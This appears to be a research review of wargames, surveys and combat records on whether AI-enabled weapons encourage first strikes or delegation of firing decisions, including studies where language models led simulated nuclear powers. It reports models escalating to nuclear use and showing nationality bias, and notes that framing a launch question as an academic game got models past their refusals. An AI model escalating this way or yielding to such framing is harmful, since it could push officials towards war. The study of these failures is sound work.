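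That team also planned to tell Other State about the order, so that Other State would see no point in hacking the command system. RAND's players had also used automatic fire to show resolve. Another vulnerable team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, would retaliate automatically if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The threat might well deter a hacker, but it would commit Our State to a nuclear attack over a conventional defeat.

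The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues found it by reading the plans and surveys. They report that many teams chose automation but give no percentages for the four groups, so we can't tell how much more often vulnerable teams did so than teams with no weakness. The plans show that experienced people will propose automatic nuclear launch without anyone suggesting it, which is surprising given how firmly governments say they would keep a human in the loop.

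### How far hacking resembles AI

AI could give a government the same kind of advantage as the hack. Software that found a rival's mobile missile launchers would also raise hopes of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, and its owner could overestimate it just as easily. The cyber game suggests that governments that think they are ahead deserve at least as much attention as governments that are afraid, which are the focus of most writing about AI and first strikes.

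AI could also create the weakness. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that early warning once depended on a few satellites, so losing one was a disaster. Advanced militaries now have many sensors and can use machine learning to fill the gaps when some fail, but the data flow to a few processing centres. A hacker who altered the data slightly could lead officers to distrust everything from the centre. The article describes this kind of attack as the most dangerous for escalation. A government that doubted its warning system might turn to predelegation, as the vulnerable teams did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise predicts that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend mainly on whether each side could still retaliate after an attack.

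The comparison with AI is weakest for the most reassuring result, the restraint of the vulnerable teams. The hack would have stopped a team's weapons from launching, and some vulnerable players suspected it already had, whereas AI targeting threatens to destroy weapons that still work. A leader who expects to lose 45 of 50 working missiles within the hour has a reason to launch immediately, which a leader with a broken command system lacks. The teams' restraint therefore does little to answer the warning about disarming attacks in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

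Hacking also looks less violent. Many players used the cyber weapon because they thought it was less escalatory than other options, and some hoped that Other State would never find out who was responsible. Schneider told The Record that players respond less violently to cyberattacks than to physical ones. She suspects that people get some emotional distance from the time it takes to work out whether something was attacked or simply failed. An AI-guided missile that hits a launcher kills the crew and leaves a crater. Players might be slower to order such a strike than a hack, and its victims would probably be angrier.

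A hack can also stop working at any moment, for instance if the other side updates its software. The researchers warned players in the slides that nobody knew how long their access would last, which was a reason to use it quickly. Better target recognition would not usually fail so suddenly, although a rival could gradually defeat it with decoys. The researchers also deliberately made the hack far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. An AI system that found only half of a rival's launchers might not make anyone as confident.

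### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In RAND's exploratory game, the major battle came only after the first deaths, but one game could not show whether the deaths led to it. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 players from national security backgrounds, who played seven games in teams of three to five.

The players are American military planners. Katunia, which has a territorial dispute with an American ally, uses a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. In four of the games the aircraft is a Predator drone. In the other three it is an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and the four people aboard die. The players have 30 minutes to recommend a response of their own design.

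All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that the three teams in favour of strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is about as clear as a sample of that size could produce.

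The teams that lost a drone worried that Katunia would shoot down more aircraft if they did not respond, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future drones or a show of force near the border. But they joked about the loss, and one officer said that the team was "not going to war over a Predator". Players who had lost a crew were angrier. They also argued that Katunia would kill more Americans unless they damaged its air defences. Even so, they tried to limit the fighting. One team chose to hit a single missile site from outside Katunian airspace, and another picked military hangars where few people were likely to die.

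The crewed MC-12 costs about $17 million and the Predator drone just over $4 million, but this difference probably mattered little, because the teams that lost the crewed plane talked about the people and never mentioned the money. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. On average, they wanted a weaker response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. This suggests that endangering a pilot is enough to provoke a stronger response.

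Milder retaliation does not necessarily make a crisis safer overall. A government that expects little punishment for shooting down a drone may shoot down more of them, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in a separate wargame. Governments may also send drones where they would not send pilots. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed drones may make leaders more willing to use force because it seems less risky.

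If replacing crewed aircraft with drones made shootdowns four times as common but each one a tenth as likely to lead to war, the risk of war would fall by 60 per cent. If shootdowns became 20 times as common instead, the risk would double. Lin-Greenberg's main experiment provides evidence about the effect of each shootdown, but little about how much more common shootdowns would become. The effect of each shootdown might also grow with repetition. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to respond more strongly once its losses start to weaken its forces, which would happen sooner to a country with a small fleet.

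In this scenario, a remote crew flew the Predator without AI. The restraint would probably extend to an autonomous drone, which also has nobody aboard, but it would not apply if the drone killed people. If such a drone mistakenly killed members of a Katunian patrol, Katunia would have deaths to avenge and might not believe that the software was to blame.

### What made players attack or give up control

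Only the first round of the CSIS game required players to respond before the other side had used force. It is therefore the only direct evidence on first strikes in these experiments, and it shows no significant effect of not knowing about a rival's AI. The cyber game is better evidence on what makes people willing to attack a rival's nuclear forces once a conflict has begun. Players were more willing to attack when their technology gave them something to gain than when they had something to fear. If AI works the same way, it may make the state that has it more willing to attack than the state facing it, but nobody has yet replaced the hack in the game with AI that finds missile launchers.

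Lin-Greenberg's players instead had to decide how to retaliate. Their restraint could keep a small attack from becoming a war, even if the lack of a crew had made that attack more tempting. A study that counted only who fired first would leave out this restraint and make drones look more dangerous than they are.

Only the cyber game offers any evidence on delegation. Its players loosened control because they feared that their orders would not get through, not to gain speed or accuracy. In RAND's tactical game, jamming created the same problem for remote-controlled vehicles. Instead of automating, a government with this fear can build more communication links and rely less on a few central hubs, as Schneider and colleagues recommend for nuclear forces. It would then have less reason to let a machine or a junior officer launch, and a rival would be less confident that a hack would work.

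## Games played by language models

Games played by language models test how a model decides when it plays a president or a general. They don't test whether a human president would attack because a rival has AI-guided missiles, though news reports often treat them as evidence about AI weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object even to calling them wargames, because they see wargames as a method for studying human judgement.

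The results also matter because staff officers already ask language models for plans, as a team at the US Army War College did in 2025. A model that recommends attacks too readily could push a government towards war even if an officer approves every shot. A country that takes advice from such a model could face this danger without owning any AI-enabled weapons.

An early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put several AI agents into simulated conflicts. All five models tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The reasons they generated included deterrence and the benefits of striking first. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the models or the games caused the escalation.

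### The Stanford crisis with simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the same Taiwan Strait crisis game that its 48 human teams played. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion among a six-person team, about 1,050 words per move, and chose the team's orders. The researchers ran 80 games per set-up, with ten simulated teams playing each of the game's eight versions. The simulated players had backgrounds based on the human players' survey answers.

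Overall, the models' choices were much like the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models matched people less closely, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a human player.

In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the AI pick targets while a person fired. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to set the defences to fire automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were therefore fairly cautious about both shooting first and letting a machine decide to shoot.

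The weapon's stated accuracy had no significant effect on any of the three models or on people. This only weakly supports the human result, because the models may not have used the figure at all. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5, while China's behaviour in the second move affected all three models.

The researchers also gave the simulated players extreme personalities, such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath". This made no significant difference to the orders, although real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably command a fleet differently. The simulated discussions also lacked real argument, showing what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A hundred simulated teams are therefore more like one player answering a hundred times than like a hundred teams. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions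 would not capture how weird people are.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most widely reported figure from these games comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of games. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

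On each turn, both models assess the situation and forecast each other's next move. Each then announces an intention and chooses an action, which can differ from the announced intention. Neither model sees the other's action until both have chosen.

The menu has 30 actions. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they were before the crisis. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten are nuclear, beginning with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" and ending with an attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne rated every action on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

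Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, whoever held more territory won.

| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
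| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95 per cent is 20 of 21 games. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The figure may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because it covers every action rated 450 or more, including two that only threaten the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne (2026) adds in a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?*, that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even when reminded how devastating it would be.

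The other two all-out wars came from a rule Payne added to simulate accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more severe, and only the player responsible knew that it was a mistake. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. This is inadvertent escalation, but Payne chose how likely it was. At 10 per cent per action, a game with 20 nuclear-level actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of the games had one.

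GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate more when games had a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a plot to overthrow the government and a winner-take-all race for minerals. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

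The deadlines also have little to do with the speed of weapons. A model with 15 turns left can write pages of reasoning on each one, whereas a captain with 90 seconds before a missile lands may have no time to think. With a deadline, a losing position became final for GPT-5.2. In the minerals game, it wrote, "There is no future turn to recover," then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

### Rules that reward the higher move

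Payne's scoring makes that strike look sensible. After each turn, the side that chose the action with the higher rating gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two ratings is larger. A player who is behind on the last turn must therefore choose a more severe action than its rival or lose. A concession has a rating below zero, so it widens the gap and gives away more territory. Territory and surrender determine who wins, regardless of how many people die.

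Another rule favours nuclear use over nuclear threats. Suppose the rival is fighting an all-out conventional war, which rates 100. A threat to destroy the rival's cities rates 850 but counts as only 350 if nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon. A limited nuclear strike rates 450 and counts in full, so it gains more territory than the threat. After the strike, any later threat to destroy cities counts as 850. The models were not given these numbers, but after each turn they were told who had gained territory.

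The same rules help to explain why nuclear weapons rarely made a rival back down. A player who responded to a nuclear strike with restraint would usually have lost ground faster. Payne's figures for how often rivals backed down range from 14 to 25 per cent, depending on which actions count.

The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so they must have had some tendencies of their own, even if the game determined how far they acted on those tendencies. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines and lost all four that it played against other models. Claude often threatened cities but never ordered an all-out attack.

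League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from a game with other rules. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their models led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They tried three versions:

1. Both sides set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
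2. Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. Both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The models then used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also had no set goals and allowed free-form moves, and they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, varying whether the game sets a goal and whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own. If only the runs with a set goal turned nuclear, the escalation in the earlier studies would be due more to the games' rules than to the models.

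*Human vs. Machine* had already made a similar comparison, running the Taiwan Strait crisis with and without the president's three priorities, the first of which was to protect American lives. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels and use automatic fire more often. The only change in GPT-4 and GPT-4o was that they became less likely to order the fleet to hold fire. All three models moved towards shooting, although the third priority was to avoid escalation. This supports League and Dawson's suspicion, at least for older models, and shows that even a defensive goal can make a model more likely to shoot.

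Panda and Reddie look for the cause in the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, discuss threats and resolve at length, while much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events, apparently because the model was repeating its training data.

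Training text alone would not explain why League and Dawson's models found a way out twice and then used nuclear weapons. Both explanations could be true if a goal gives a model a reason to win and its training text suggests threats as the way to do it. In that case, designers could reduce escalation by changing either the goal or the training text. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that two simple, non-technical changes to an existing wargame were enough to control escalation.

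The wording of a prompt can matter as well. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five older models for advice in a version of the Stanford crisis, without giving them a list of actions to choose from. They scored each pair of answers from 0 for identical to about 1 for unrelated. In a trial on ordinary questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. By this measure, all five models gave substantially different advice when asked the same question repeatedly. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the models' built-in randomness.

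Running a game many times does not remove these problems. League and Dawson point out that repeating a game with one model measures that model very precisely, including its biases. Repeating Payne's games with the same models and rules would probably produce a figure close to 95 per cent again. A government could not use that figure to estimate how often a different model, with different instructions, would recommend a nuclear strike.

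### A model across the table from officers

In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The organisers required it to make a single Russian decision each turn and to weigh strategic aims, the risk of escalation and pressure from Russian institutions. Its decisions therefore partly reflected the organisers' idea of Russia, as a human expert's would have under the same instructions.

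Games like this can show how officers react to a machine opponent, which is closer to the original question about human leaders. In the institute's earlier game, for example, one team attacked a timid AI council. Similarly, in Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back when there was no deadline, and its rivals adapted by pressing harder. A test that counts only a model's own aggressive moves would miss the danger that its restraint encourages aggression from opponents.

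Some organisers also let a model decide what happens after each move. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warn that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the game. If a player sends a patrol boat near a harbour and the model describes this as an attack, the other side will retaliate against an attack that nobody ordered. Matlin and Riedl call this "escalation-through-adjudication". They also warn of "decision laundering", and of games that fail to produce new strategies.

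Matlin and Riedl argue that wargames that rely on language models should not inform military plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the game is safe for that use. Until then, they would use such games only to look for failures in models that might influence decisions. Payne's study is a good example of looking for such failures. GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline would give an army good reason to test its own software under one.

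### When striking first wins

One of Payne's scenarios gives the players an explicit reason to attack first. Intelligence agencies report that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. According to the briefing, whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate" and whoever hesitates faces annihilation, so a model that launches is doing what the briefing recommends. Every term in Schelling's formula favours attack, because p is high, c3 is enormous, and c1 and c2 are small by comparison.

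Even so, the models did not all attack early. Claude opened one game against Gemini by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, because it had also been told in its briefing that the intelligence had significant gaps. It then escalated gradually and won. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn, but according to its own explanation, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, so this was not strictly a first strike. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, even though it had been told in its briefing that survival required preemption.

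The side that Payne labelled the aggressor won ten of the tournament's 18 games between different models. Payne calls this a modest first-mover advantage, but the evidence for one is weak. A fair coin gives ten or more heads in 18 tosses about 41 per cent of the time, and the aggressor did not necessarily shoot first.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) uses a simpler game, in which one side can gain by striking and has no attack to fear. Two countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it destroys the other and wins. Here c1 is below zero, so a player who cares only about winning should strike however peaceful the rival is. The researchers gave nine models the same history of the crisis and varied only the language of the prompt. The paper's full title ends with the advice to try asking in Japanese. That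 advice would make no sense if models simply calculated the best move, because the payoffs are the same in every language.

The framing of the question also affected whether the models would answer. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike to an official who asked directly, although an official could use the same framing to get around a refusal.

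An informal test of newer models found that the victims' nationality, which has nothing to do with military advantage, can also affect whether a model strikes. In the blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that they could prevent this only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi struck most of the time, whatever the victims' nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese, but in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern. The two countries were already at war and the attack was certain, so the test shows little about how a model would respond to an uncertain warning in peacetime.

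None of these games gave some players AI-enabled weapons and others ordinary ones, so they do not directly test whether such weapons lead to first strikes. League and Dawson's second version came closest, by giving one side a new weapon and a small advantage. In the few runs they tried, the extra weapon did not lead to war, but the explicit goal did. If human leaders behave the same way, which the game cannot show, a government's goals in a crisis may matter more than its new weapons.

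There is even less evidence on delegation. The newest test, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published with CSIS on 3 December, covers how models answer questions about nuclear policy, not whether they would let a weapon fire without approval. The Stanford game appears to be the only one in which models set rules of engagement for an AI-enabled weapon, and its newest model dates from 2024. The researchers did not vary the system's speed for either the models or the human teams.

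Researchers could test the effect of speed quickly with current models. League and Dawson estimate that hundreds of runs take hours, while dozens of games with people take months. Researchers would need to repeat the test with reworded briefings and several models, to check that the result did not depend on the wording or on one company's training. The results would be useful to any military whose staff ask a model to draft rules of engagement, but researchers would still need human players to learn whether a commander would accept the draft.

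## What surveys and combat experience add

Researchers can check wargames against surveys and combat records. A survey reaches more officers than a wargame, but its questions are simpler and respondents don't have to defend their answers to colleagues. Combat records cover real decisions, but nobody can replay a battle without the AI to see what would have changed.

This evidence suggests that people respond to how accurate a system is, although the Stanford teams did not detectably change their orders. It also suggests that militaries mostly settle how much a machine may decide while designing, buying and training with a weapon, long before any crisis like those in the games.

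### Weapons that officers support without trusting

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read about a new military technology that used AI. In four groups, the technology made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

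Compared with that fifth group, officers' trust was 18.8 per cent lower when a machine oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5 per cent lower when people did. Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight the most of the four types, yet they trusted it significantly less than they supported it.

Lushenko suggests that the officers expected such weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, and felt obliged to accept them. If so, speed can lead people to accept delegating decisions to a machine they don't trust. But the survey did not vary speed, so the experiment did not test Lushenko's interpretation.

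Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports another experiment at the same colleges. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI technologies that the US Army might use in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each technology had a random mix of nine features, so the effect of each feature can be measured separately. According to Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings.

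| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared by people and machine | −9 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +7 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +9 |
| Large contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +5 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −31 |
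| China or Russia also has it | Saudi Arabia also has it | No significant change |

If the effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system of the highest precision about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control. Greater precision could therefore make up for the trust lost when human control is reduced. It would compensate less for weapons, because the combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 12 points. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

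These results seem to contradict the Stanford experiment, where a similar difference in accuracy had no detectable effect. One reason may be that each of Lushenko's officers saw several levels of precision in a row, which makes the difference hard to miss, while each Stanford team saw only one figure. The studies also measured different outcomes. Average trust was 59 for moderately precise systems and 70 for the most precise, but an officer whose trust rises by that much may still want to approve every shot.

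The officers also trusted shared control more than fully manual operation, so they were not opposed to all automation. Younger people may be more willing to use it. In Lushenko's follow-up with nearly 500 cadets in university officer training, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission.

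### When people follow the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people would follow a machine's bad advice, which a questionnaire about trust can't show. The experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

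People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done badly in practice rounds also changed their answers more often. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures measure how often people deferred to the AI, not how often it misled them.

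Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

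The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference. So future officers seem to use information about reliability, at least when deciding about one aircraft at a time.

Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It might, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is harder to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds in the analysis, it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with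 the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Ignoring a machine's correct output can be as deadly as acting on its errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Accuracy can also make supervision worse. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 500 correct answers in a row, a reviewer has little reason to check the next one carefully. A machine might therefore make most of the decisions even when a commander keeps a human in the loop.

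### Threats that a computer would carry out

Leaders may also want to automate a weapon to make a threat more frightening, as RAND's players did with their autonomy settings. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether this works for nuclear threats. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

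Participants first read a scenario in which Putin does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read that he has threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO disobeys. In one version of the threat, Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants in the first two studies read one version of the threat, and the members of parliament (MPs) read both.

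| Participants | Does automation make a nuclear attack seem likelier if NATO disobeys? | Does it make people more willing to give in? | Does it make an accidental launch seem likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes: 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, against 11 per cent without automation | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
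| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39 per cent, against 38.5) | Yes: support for defying Putin was about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28 per cent, against 26) |

The second study and the version given to the MPs left out a sentence saying that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In the second study, automation no longer had a significant effect on people's willingness to give in, so the first result may have depended partly on dramatic wording.

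Oddly, the MPs became more willing to give in even though they didn't think a nuclear attack was any likelier. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something so unprecedented. The effect was fairly small, at nine per cent of 117 MPs, or about ten people.

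The scenario is close to the best case for automation, because in it British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has turned the system on. Still, the result suggests leaders could gain from automating a nuclear threat even when they have plenty of time to decide. The first study also found that an explicit nuclear threat increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, but automation did not significantly add to these effects. A leader who has already decided to make such a threat might therefore see little further downside to automating it.

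The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch process during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. That official still made the final decision, so the system was closer to predelegation than to a machine deciding to fire. Soviet leaders also had to build it long before any crisis in which they might have used it.

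Political promises may restrain governments more than fear of accidents does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi supported human control over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Britain and France have made similar commitments, but they do not list Russia, the country making the threat in their experiment.

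### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery detected it. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an identification signal, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the jet.

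Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error, and the military's habit of relying on automated settings made that error more likely to become fatal.

In the case of the Tornado, a game might ask whether the crew should have trusted the machine in that minute. But the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, published in 2004, listed several earlier problems:

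- The software used broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, because it had to cover many types from around the world.
- The crew's training emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. It had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.

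The crew followed their rules of engagement. They were formally in control, but engineers, trainers and planners had already made it very likely that they would fire. The need for speed also mattered, because a real missile could have destroyed the battery while they checked. But it affected them largely through their training, since nobody decided that morning to give the machine more authority.

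A 2005 review by the US Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's design was poorly matched to the war in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack but can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each flight had passed one battery and the software had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

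### Automatic guns and Directive 3000.09

Warships offer the closest real equivalent to the choice in the Stanford game. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun carried by US Navy ships since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew switch it to automatic. CNN reported that the destroyer USS *Gravely* used one in January 2024 against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in a little over five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to usefully consider and approve a shot.

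A crew can still choose when to switch on such a gun, possibly during a crisis. But the navy decided decades earlier to buy a last line of defence that needs an automatic mode to work well, so the captain's alternative may be to have no last line of defence. The Stanford players had an easier choice because their new system lost only part of its effectiveness with a human in the loop.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The supervised defences that the Pentagon already allowed in 2012 are exempt from this review. These are the weapons for which the need for speed most justifies delegating firing decisions to machines, and the exemption lets the armed forces treat that delegation as routine.

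A war could still lead the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon sooner, because the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Officials who might be thousands of miles from the fighting would make that decision for a whole type of weapon. An update to the directive, like the one the White House ordered in June 2026, can affect far more engagements than one captain's choice of setting.

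### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming gives both sides a more immediate reason to automate. Small attack drones often lose their radio link near the target, either because the enemy is jamming it or because the drone has flown too low for the signal to reach it. Like earlier versions of the Switchblade, some can keep chasing a target that the operator picked before the link dropped.

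Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to between one and two. A commander who is short of drones and trained pilots would find this attractive even without time pressure or fear of a surprise attack.

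Whether this counts as delegation depends on who chose the target. If the operator picked a vehicle and the drone hits it, a person made the engagement decision. If the software loses that vehicle and picks another, the machine has made a new engagement decision. Even when a person chose the target, they may lose the ability to reverse the decision. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and an operator without a link cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target during that time.

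The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 made the same distinction. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft would not, if it lost its link, attack targets that no operator had selected. The V2U, the Russian drone that can reportedly choose a target without a link, would not meet that requirement.

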